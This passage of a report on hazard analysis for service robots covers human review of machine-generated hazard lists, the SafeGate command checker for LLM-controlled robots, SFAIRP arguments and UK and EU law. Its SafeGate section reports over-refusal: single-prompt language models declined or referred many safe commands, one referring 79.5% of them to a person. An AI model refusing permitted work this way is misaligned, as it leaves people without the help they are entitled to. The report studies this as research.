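where s is the share of the engineer's ability that survives the first three effects, and t is the share of the time that managers leave. Siddique sets m at 0.65, h at 0.85 and t at 0.6. For s, Siddique multiplies 0.8 for the narrowed scope, 0.3 for the time left after checking and 0.7 for lost confidence, which gives 0.168. The engineer then finds only about 9% of the hazards that the machine missed, and the total is 68%, worse than the engineer alone.

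| Way of working | Share of hazards found in Siddique's model |
|---|---|
| One engineer without a machine | 85% |
| The machine writes a list and the engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the machine work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| The machine only formats and cross-checks documents | 84% |
| The engineer writes a list and the machine looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique presents these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Some of the differences between them come from unequal assumptions. The 68% includes a 40% cut in time, but the 90% for an engineer who goes first does not. With the same cut, the 90% falls to 67%, and the advantage of going first disappears.

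The factor of 0.3 is also doubtful. It is based on the assumption that an engineer with 30% of the time to explore finds 30% as many new hazards. People usually find the obvious hazards early, so the true loss could be much smaller. But the machine will probably have listed those already, and the engineer may need the extra time to find less obvious ones, such as the blocked fire exit.

There is good evidence that people working with automated systems can become less watchful or defer to wrong advice. Siddique cites decades of research showing this, and in a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. None of this research tested whether engineers find fewer hazards after reading a machine-generated list of hazards.

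In the same experiment, AI improved the consultants' work on other tasks. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT alone could be inadequate for STPA, but that a carefully designed collaboration with it could outperform human experts. They studied an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. These results are evidence against a general rule that machine assistance makes an analysis worse, though they fit Siddique's view that the way of working matters.

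Human analysts are also not free of narrowing before a machine arrives. The task diagram at the warfarin clinic kept both teams from listing needle injuries, and the SHARD worksheet kept the Bristol team's attention on the bar. A model that suggests something outside the diagram could widen the search. The effect also depends on how good the machine is. By Siddique's formula, reviewing the machine's list is no worse than working alone once the machine finds about 84% of hazards. (Siddique gives the threshold as 74%, but that doesn't follow from the formula.)

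Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which half the engineers review a machine's list and half write their own first, then check both groups' results against accident reports. Siddique calls for studies of this kind and argues that safety engineering has nothing like the standard benchmarks that software developers use. *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, is a step towards one, but testing the model alone doesn't measure how its output affects the person reading it.

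A design team's engineers can write their own hazard list before anyone reads the machine-generated one. This adds no work if the team already planned to make both lists, and the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how many hazards are missing from both. Two lists from the same language model would be less informative because both are likely to omit the same hazards.

### Finding hazards while the robot works

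Even a very good list covers only the surroundings that designers expected. Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded in 2014 that an ESHA could provide safety functions for an initial set of interactions, but that a truly dependable robot would have to identify new features itself and develop safe ways to deal with them. It would need to learn, recognise when something was unfamiliar, and investigate it. They suggested storing the ESHA guidewords in the robot so that it could extend its designers' analysis.

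The robot waiter might meet a balloon tied to a chair by a long ribbon. It has no entry for balloons, but it could classify the ribbon as a linear obstacle and the balloon as a volume that moves without a purpose. It could then apply what its designers decided about similar things, such as keeping its wheels away from cables. Categories based on what the robot senses are useful here, as long as they don't lead it to treat stair edges like cables.

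A robot can create risks by investigating its surroundings. If it nudges an unfamiliar bag to see whether it moves, it may knock over the drink behind it. The robot may also be alone with a resident, without the nearby adult that a child usually has when learning by prodding things. Dogramadzi and colleagues left these problems to future work.

#### Safety policies

Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2011) argued in *Online hazard analysis for autonomous robots* that design methods from manufacturing don't suit robots in changing environments. The following year, Woodman and colleagues described a safety system that moved some of the analysis onto the robot. The system is built from safety policies, which are rules that sit between the robot's controller and its motors. Each policy compares sensor readings with a limit and then allows, slows or stops particular movements.

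One policy lets the robot move near a person only if

distance to the person > speed × stopping time + minimum distance

A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second that takes 0.4 seconds to stop, with a minimum distance of 0.3 metres, would have to stay more than 0.5 metres away. The rule also requires at least 75% confidence in the sensor reading. If the readings become erratic, the confidence drops and the robot stops, even if the last reading showed an empty room.

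The team wrote 22 policies for a robot that sorts parts. Seven came from their checklist of environmental and user hazards, including policies that stop the robot if the floor is too wet or its weight changes unexpectedly. These policies can respond to events that nobody listed. The moisture policy would stop the robot for a spilled milkshake as well as for water, and the weight policy might stop it when a child climbs on.

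In simulation, the safety system blocked an inserted command to drive into a table. It took an average of 218 milliseconds to respond to a person in front of the robot. The robot travelled about 3 centimetres in that time at its speed of 0.15 metres per second, but at one metre per second it would have travelled 22 centimetres before it began to brake. Woodman added experiments on physical hardware in a 2013 thesis, *Novel approaches for the safety of human-robot interaction*.

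These policies detect dangers during operation, but people chose which dangers to look for. Woodman and colleagues proposed giving the robot an internal simulation so that it could find new ones. The robot would model the room around it, try out several ways of doing its task, check each for hazards and choose a safe one. A robot waiter could discover in simulation that the shortest route takes it between a parent and a toddler. It would miss a slippery floor if its model treated the floor as dry.

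In 2012, the team expected manual analysis to become infeasible for adaptable robots and wrote that no automated replacement existed. Language models now automate part of the analysis.

### Checking each command with SafeGate

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which analyses each command just before the robot carries it out. Designers can't list every task in advance, but SafeGate needs to analyse only the one just requested.

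A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, what is known about the user, and the robot's abilities. It looks for hazards at three levels, considering the task alone, then the task in this environment, and then the task for this user. At each level, it considers four kinds of hazard:

- physical, such as burns;
- psychological, such as fear or loss of privacy;
- operational, such as a load too heavy for the robot;
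- consequential, such as an object left where someone will trip over it.

For example, a user might tell a robot to "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". At the task level, the coffee could burn someone. At the environment level, there may be toys on the floor between the kitchen and the daughter. At the user level, the command doesn't give the daughter's age, so the model should record it as missing information instead of treating her as an adult.

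The next stage matches each hazard to a human-written template that sets out conditions for preventing it. Ordinary software then uses fixed rules to decide whether to authorise the task. It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It asks a person if essential information is missing, the model is uncertain about a critical hazard, or a hazard has no template. Otherwise, it authorises the task. Fixed rules make the decision easier to check than a language model's verdict, but the decision still depends on the hazards a language model identified.

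An authorised task comes with a contract, a set of conditions that the robot must respect. Some must hold throughout, some before a particular action, and others stop the robot at once. For the coffee, the conditions might be that the cup stays upright, that the daughter is seated before the robot hands it over, and that the robot halts if someone comes too close. Software checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and again before and after each action.

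Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on a benchmark of 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some too ambiguous to judge. They compared SafeGate with two language models given a single prompt, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that check commands against safety constraints.

| | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
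| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Can't refer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Can't refer |

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and refused few safe ones, a strong result for this benchmark. With a sample of 100, the true rate of authorising unsafe commands could still be about 3%. The structured analysis evidently helped, because GPT-4o, the model SafeGate ran on, authorised only about half of the safe commands when given a single prompt.

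SafeGate did much worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for clarification. It asked about only 28.3% of them and made a decision about the rest, while GPT-4o alone asked about 91.3%. This may be the most important category for a home robot, because people often leave out information. Someone who asks for "the bottle" may not remember that there are two in the fridge.

In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. Since every task was hazardous, a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly, so the earlier benchmark is better evidence. The team also tried SafeGate on a real robot, but reported only qualitative results.

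When SafeGate finds a hazard that no template covers, it prompts the user to create a new template. In a café, that user may be a new employee with customers waiting, and a template written in a hurry could authorise the task without making it safe. It would be better to send the request to the manufacturer and refuse the task until an engineer has answered.

### What the robot doesn't detect or understand

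SafeGate's language model works from a description of the scene. If the description omits the guide dog under the table, the model can account for the dog only as something that cafés sometimes contain. In the benchmark, the researchers supplied the descriptions. A working robot would have to produce its own from its cameras and other sensors, and would leave out anything the sensors missed.

The pane of glass that the courier robot mistakes for a gap is therefore as hard for an online check as it was for the designers. Better reasoning about the same data might help a little, since two people walking in step with their arms held out are probably carrying something. A sensor that detects glass, such as an ultrasonic one, would help more.

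Sensors can also detect an object but miss what matters about it for safety. A robot may detect a bucket but not the bleach in it, or a person but not that they are about to faint. Contracts and safety policies have the same limit, because software can check a condition such as "the floor is dry" only as well as the robot can measure moisture.

A language model's response time limits what it can do once the robot is moving. If a model takes three seconds to analyse a scene, a robot travelling at one metre per second covers three metres before it gets the answer. Simple policies like those of Woodman and colleagues are fast enough to respond to a child who runs out, while a language model can examine the task before the robot sets off. A robot probably needs both, with the simple policies able to override the language model.

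When a robot detects something it can't interpret, it still has to respond. Both safety systems stop the robot when a check fails, but stopping can itself be dangerous, as it is for the dressing robot. Backing away may be no safer if someone is standing behind the robot. To choose a safe response, the robot needs information about the object and the people nearby, but it lacks that information.

Designers can prepare a few responses in advance, such as slowing down, keeping the load level, moving to a known clear space and calling for help. These work for many unfamiliar objects, but each needs its own hazard analysis, and the robot has to use them rarely. In SafeGate's benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash referred 79.5% of the safe commands to a person. If a robot waiter referred safe commands to café staff that often, they would soon approve the requests without reading them, or carry the drinks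 themselves.

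## What a designer can credibly claim about hazard coverage

Before a robot waiter starts work in a café, its manufacturer has to tell the café owner, an insurer or a safety inspector how thoroughly it has searched for hazards. After an accident, a court may ask the same question. The manufacturer could make any of four claims, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
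|---|---|
| We found all the hazards. | Proof that nothing is missing from the list |
| We found all the reasonably foreseeable hazards. | Proof that a competent engineer would have added nothing to the list |
| We considered every category of feature for the stated tasks and environments. | A worksheet with an entry under every guideword, or a reason for having none, for each task and environment |
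| We followed a documented method. | The written procedure, and dated records of the work |

### How the four claims hold up

No evidence could support a designer's claim to have found every hazard, because the robot's surroundings and working life have no fixed limits. One accident of an unlisted kind would disprove the claim.

A designer can claim to have found all the reasonably foreseeable hazards even if some are missing, as long as a competent engineer would have missed them too, but this claim is still very hard to support. In Shebl's hospital study, each team missed about two-thirds of the failures that the other team found with the same method. Competent people had foreseen those failures, so neither team could truthfully have made this claim. A second team analyzing a robot can likewise disprove the claim by finding foreseeable hazards that the first team missed, but it can't prove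 the claim, because both teams may have overlooked the same hazard.

In 2014, Dogramadzi and colleagues believed that designers could claim to have "taken all reasonably foreseeable steps to identify hazards" if their robots had only a few tasks in predictable places, as the committee behind ISO 13482 expected of the first generation. They believed that designers of more sophisticated robots could not make this claim.

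Their wording refers to the steps designers took. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that manufacturers will have to show they have identified all reasonably foreseeable hazards, which is a claim about the result. A team could survey several cafés, consult the waiters, have a second team repeat the search, and still forget about milkshakes. It would have taken every step anyone could reasonably ask, but its list would lack a foreseeable hazard.

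A designer can credibly make the claim about steps for a simple robot waiter, but the claim about the result is doubtful even for a robot this simple, given how much the hospital teams missed. For a robot with 20 tasks in five environments, designers can make the claim about steps only if they can justify stopping before they have examined every pair of features.

Of the four claims, the one about categories is the strongest that designers can support with documents alone, because an outsider can check it by reading the worksheet. However, covering every category doesn't guarantee covering every instance, so a worksheet that lists only "cats" under "animals" would pass. The claim also needs a list of tasks. If a robot accepts any spoken instruction, its manufacturer can make the claim only for the tasks it has analysed, and has to stop the robot from doing others.

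The easiest claim to prove is that the designers followed a documented method, but this shows little about what they found. The Bristol team followed SHARD carefully in 2011, but none of its guidewords led them to consider the child. Designers still need records of how they applied the method, because nobody could check the claim about categories without them.

### The SFAIRP argument

UK safety law requires many employers and manufacturers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), a standard engineers also call "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A safety measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, under a test from the 1949 Court of Appeal case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A cheap floor sensor that stops a robot from falling downstairs onto someone would easily pass this test, but rebuilding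 every café with a cushioned floor would not.

Harper and Caleb-Solly propose to base the safety argument for autonomous systems on this standard. They describe three things a developer can try to show:

- it was not reasonably practicable to do more than the developer did;
- there was no better practicable means than the one the developer used;
- the cause of the harm lay outside the scope of the developer's undertaking.

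The standard applies to the search for hazards as well as to the measures that follow. In the care-home robot worked example, a second team costs $27,000 and may find many more hazards, so a manufacturer would struggle to call it disproportionate. Spending an hour on each of the 117,480 triples costs $35 million, which a manufacturer could reasonably refuse to spend.

#### Why the evidence can't depend on who the analysts are

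Harper and Caleb-Solly write that the evidence must be objective, meaning independent of the people who produced it. A developer can't defend itself by pointing to its analysts' long experience or conscientious work. The legal standard is what a "reasonable person" would have done, which in engineering means a competent specialist. If such a specialist could plausibly have identified a hazard that the developer missed, the developer failed to identify all the foreseeable hazards.

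The rule also helps inspectors, who can check whether the worksheet has an entry for "animals" and whether the robot detects a dog, but can't measure how well an analyst imagined possible hazards.

Finding particular hazards with ESHA depends heavily on what the analysts know. Harper and Caleb-Solly accept that the method can supply only the evidence about categories. Designers can make some of the remaining evidence checkable by keeping photographs from site visits, the accident reports they consulted, and the lists each team wrote separately before comparing them.

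Harper and Caleb-Solly also require the finished safety case to show exhaustive coverage of potential hazards, a complete analysis of the system's scope, an exhaustive search for safety measures, and a systematic comparison of each measure's costs and benefits. Read literally, exhaustive coverage means that the developer has found every hazard. They concede that this may be impossible in an unbounded environment, where a developer may also be unable to show that a cause of harm lay outside the system's scope or that a further search was impracticable. A SFAIRP argument for a robot waiter therefore works best with firm limits on where the robot may go and what it may do.

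#### When the remaining risk is still too high

A developer may do everything reasonably practicable and still build a dangerous robot. Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge this, and say that engineering analysis can't determine how much remaining risk is acceptable. They leave that decision to legislators and politicians.

For example, suppose a robot helps frail people down a staircase, and there is no affordable way to catch both the robot and the person if the robot slips. The manufacturer may have adopted every practicable measure, but society may still prefer a stairlift. A SFAIRP argument shows that the manufacturer could not reasonably have made this robot safer, but not that anyone should use it.

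### Risk targets and testing

A manufacturer might hope to avoid these arguments about foreseeability by setting a numerical target, such as no more than one serious injury in ten million hours of operation. The robot's true injury rate is

true rate = rate from hazards on the list + rate from hazards missing from the list

but the designers can calculate only the first part. Suppose they have listed 50 hazards and reduced each to one serious injury in 500 million hours. The calculated total exactly meets the target. They have overlooked milkshakes, however. If the robot meets a spilt milkshake once in 1,000 hours, and one such encounter in 1,000 seriously injures someone, that hazard alone causes one serious injury per million hours. The true rate is then 11 times the target.

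Harper and Caleb-Solly make the same point in general terms. When designers calculate how reliable a system needs to be, they assume that they have identified every hazard. If they have missed any, the reliability targets will be wrong and the system will be less safe than the law requires. Adding a safety margin helps only if the margin is large enough, and the designers have no way to tell whether it is. Comparing two teams' lists can suggest roughly how many hazards are missing, but not how often those hazards will hurt someone.

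Testing the whole robot would seem to solve this, since a real café contains milkshakes whether or not anyone has listed them. But tests can't establish very low failure rates in any reasonable time. Harper and Caleb-Solly cite a classic paper on this problem, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). If serious injuries occur at a constant average rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is

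P(no injuries) = e^(−λt)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%, so they need about

t = 3 / λ

hours without an injury. For a target of one in ten million hours, that is 30 million hours. A robot that works ten hours a day, 300 days a year, would need 10,000 years. A hundred robots would need a century, and one serious injury along the way would lengthen the test.

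A more realistic trial might run 20 robots for ten hours a day over 90 days, or 18,000 hours in total. If nobody gets hurt, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one injury in 6,000 hours. That limit is still about 1,700 times higher than the target rate. Harper and Caleb-Solly similarly write that practical test programmes usually fall short by several orders of magnitude. The result also applies only to cafés like those in the trial, and a software update could invalidate it.

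Simulation can supply many more hours of testing, but only in situations the simulator models. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that if a dangerous event never occurs in a simulation, it may be rare in reality, or the simulator may be unable to produce it. For example, a robot would never skid in a simulated café with perfectly even floors, however long the simulation ran.

Testing remains a good way to find hazards that are common but unlisted. If the robot meets a guide dog once every 2,000 hours on average, the 18,000-hour trial will almost certainly include at least one such meeting.

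### What the rules require in December 2026

#### UK duties

A robot waiter is equipment for use at work, so the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies to it. Section 6 requires designers and manufacturers to make such equipment safe so far as is reasonably practicable. They also have a separate duty to carry out or arrange any research needed to discover risks. The section makes an exception for cases that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Under section 3, the café owner, as an employer, also has a duty to protect customers.

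In a prosecution under the Act, section 40 requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A manufacturer that kept no records of its search would find this difficult.

Someone injured by the robot can also claim compensation under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer has a defence if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

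#### ISO 12100 and ISO 13482

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they still matter as a record of what competent engineers do. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, calls for a systematic search for reasonably foreseeable hazards in every phase of a machine's life. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a customer sitting on the robot. The 2010 edition remains current while ISO revises it.

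ISO 13482 applies these principles to robots that work close to people. The 2014 edition highlights unexpected movements by people and domestic animals, and unexpected surfaces underfoot. Its revision is still a final draft. The standard's list of common hazards can't replace a survey of the cafés where a particular robot will work.

Dogramadzi and colleagues hoped that future editions would make a search for non-mission interactions part of every preliminary hazard analysis. European law has since moved in this direction.

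#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to determine a machine's limits, including any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to identify the hazards the machine may generate. It defines such misuse as use not intended in the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The detailed safety requirements apply when a hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw, or in "foreseeable abnormal situations". A wet floor in a café would surely count as such a situation.

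Several provisions concern mobile machines that work without an operator's constant attention:

- Their movement must take account of the risks in the area where they are meant to travel and work.
- They must operate in a protected enclosure, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it.
- Where relevant, a human supervisor must be able to stop and restart the machine remotely or send it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while this function is inactive.

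A designer who reads the second of these can hardly call the guide dog unforeseeable. The pane of glass would also count as an obstacle, whether or not the robot's sensors can detect it.

For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", manufacturers must include hazards they can foresee from the behaviour's intended development. The control system must also keep such a machine within its "defined task and movement space". This second requirement is hard to apply to a robot that learns and accepts any instruction, because its manufacturer would first have to define the task.

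A robot can comply with the regulation and still be unsafe. If a national authority finds that a compliant machine endangers people, EU law requires the authority to make the manufacturer remove the danger or take the machine off the market. Some home robots may also fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances that certain other EU rules already cover.

In July 2026, the EU changed how its rules on artificial intelligence apply to machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), further legislation, due by 2 August 2028, will move the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents among the duties the new requirements must reflect. Robot manufacturers will therefore need a way to learn about hazards after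 their robots go on sale.

#### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation for people injured by defective products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have to write it into national law by the same date, but on 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

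Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. An injured customer has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer should have foreseen it. To decide whether the robot was defective, a court considers how safe people are entitled to expect it to be, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. If the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes a defect. A carefully completed worksheet is no defence if the robot was less safe than customers were entitled to expect.

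The manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer knew, which is stricter than asking what a competent engineer would have thought of. The defence might apply if a new floor coating blinded the robot's laser scanner and nobody had yet studied the effect, but it wouldn't apply to a spilt milkshake that the team forgot to consider. Member states can withhold the defence for some kinds of product.

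If the manufacturer keeps control of the robot through software updates, the relevant time can extend past the day of sale to include knowledge that becomes available while it has that control. A hazard that was undiscoverable in 2027 may be well known by 2029, and the manufacturer will need to have dealt with it.

### Whether automated search makes more hazards foreseeable

What a competent engineer can foresee may depend on the tools available. Language models now produce long lists of possible hazards cheaply, which suggests an argument that manufacturers should worry about:

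1. A hazard is reasonably foreseeable if one could expect a competent engineer to identify it.
2. What one can expect of a competent engineer depends on which tools exist and what they cost.
3. Language models can suggest hazards from combinations of features at very little cost.
4. One can therefore expect a competent engineer to use them.
5. The models will suggest some hazards that engineers working by hand would miss.
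6. Those hazards are therefore reasonably foreseeable.

The first premise is Harper and Caleb-Solly's test. The second follows from SFAIRP, because a developer can't claim to have used the best practicable means if a better one was available. Structural engineers have been through a similar change, and nobody would now excuse a weak bracket because checking it by hand would have taken a month.

The third premise holds for producing suggestions, which cost about one cent each in the earlier example, but reading them costs far more. The fourth is the weakest, because engineers would need good reason to trust the tools, and the ARGOS tests, for instance, did not establish what share of real hazards the tool finds. The fifth is plausible, since a team that considers features one at a time could easily miss that hot soup might scald a child when the robot brakes.

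Having a hazard somewhere on a list is different from identifying it, although a manufacturer could dispute this. Suppose a model writes a scenario for each of the 117,480 triples in the care-home example, and 100 of them call for a new safety measure. If a reviewer recognises 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the reviewer will flag 90 important scenarios and 5,869 unimportant ones, so only about 1.5% of the flagged scenarios matter. The team then has to examine almost 6,000 scenarios closely, and will probably be tired by the time it reaches the scenario with the toddler on the wet floor in low sunlight.

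This objection is strong for triples but weak for pairs. An engineer who spends one minute on each of the 4,005 pairs needs about 67 hours, which costs roughly $5,000 at $75 an hour. A company selling robots to the public could hardly call that impracticable. If the tools prove reliable enough, designers will find it harder to dismiss hazards from pairs of features as unforeseeable. For triples, much depends on whether software can also learn to rank scenarios or group them by the harm they cause, without discarding rare but important ones.

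Courts will also review the list in hindsight. After an accident, a claimant's expert can ask a model what might go wrong with a toddler, a wet floor and low sunlight, and get the right answer in seconds, but only because the accident has already identified those three features. The manufacturer can respond by showing how many other combinations looked equally likely beforehand, provided it kept its list and its reasons for rejecting entries.

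A manufacturer that skips the search for fear of creating a document that a claimant could use against it gains little protection, because neither the competent-engineer test nor the directive's defence depends on what the manufacturer knew. Running the search and leaving the results unread would be worse, because the manufacturer would then have a written warning about the hazard and no reason for ignoring it.

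### A model claim for the robot waiter

A credible claim for the robot waiter combines the claim about categories with the claim about steps, and states the limits of both. It should record details like those in the risk assessment by Belzile and colleagues: the robot's functions and sensors, the type of ground, the space available, visibility, how long and how often the robot will run, and the minimum experience its operators need.

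The claim should describe the team, even though the team's skill isn't evidence that the list is complete. A reader who knows that nobody on the team had worked with young children can look for hazards that someone with that experience would have noticed. The manufacturer should also be careful about what it excludes. If it excludes hot pans but the compartment can hold one, somebody will eventually put one in, which would count as foreseeable misuse under both ISO 12100 and the Machinery Regulation.

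Here is what such a claim might look like, with invented details:

> **Tasks.** The robot takes orders, collects one lidded drink at a time from the bar, carries it to the customer and returns to its waiting place. It weighs 40 kilograms and travels at no more than 0.75 metres per second. It accepts no other tasks, and its compartment holds only our cups and bottles. **Venues.** We designed it for indoor cafés and hotel bars on one level, with normal lighting and no step higher than one centimetre on any route. A trained member of staff must be on duty and able to stop it. **Exclusions.** The robot must not work on terraces, near open staircases, at children's parties or in rooms where people stand too close together for it to pass. It stops if it detects a drop or can't find a clear path. Staff have to enforce the other exclusions, and we have analysed what could happen if they forget. **Method.**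 We visited six cafés and two hotel bars, then applied SHARD to every task and ESHA to both kinds of venue. Every guideword has an entry or a written reason for having none. We examined features one at a time. After our engineers had finished their own lists, we screened every pair of features with the help of a language model. We have kept a record of the pairs we rejected and why. **Team.** Two teams worked separately, each with a robotics engineer, a safety engineer and an experienced waiter. A guide dog owner advised the first team, and a café manager advised the second. Nobody on either team had professional experience with young children or people who have dementia. **Results and known gaps.** The first team found 48 hazards and the second found 44, with 30 in common, for a total of 62. These figures suggest that at least eight more remain, and probably others that both teams were unlikely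 to notice. We did not systematically examine combinations of three or more features. The robot detects clear glass only within one metre, so owners must mark glass doors and partitions. **Incidents.** Staff must stop the robot and tell us the same day if it touches someone hard enough to hurt them, causes a fall, spills a drink on a person or blocks an exit. They should also report near misses. An engineer will review each report within two working days. If the same thing could happen elsewhere, we will restrict or stop every affected robot until we have a remedy, report the incident to the authorities where the law requires it, and add the hazard to our list. We will repeat the analysis before we add a task or a new kind of venue. **Claim.** Within these limits, we have considered every ESHA category and taken the steps to find hazards that one could reasonably expect of a competent engineer.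 We have reduced the risk from each identified hazard as far as is reasonably practicable, but we do not claim to have found every hazard.
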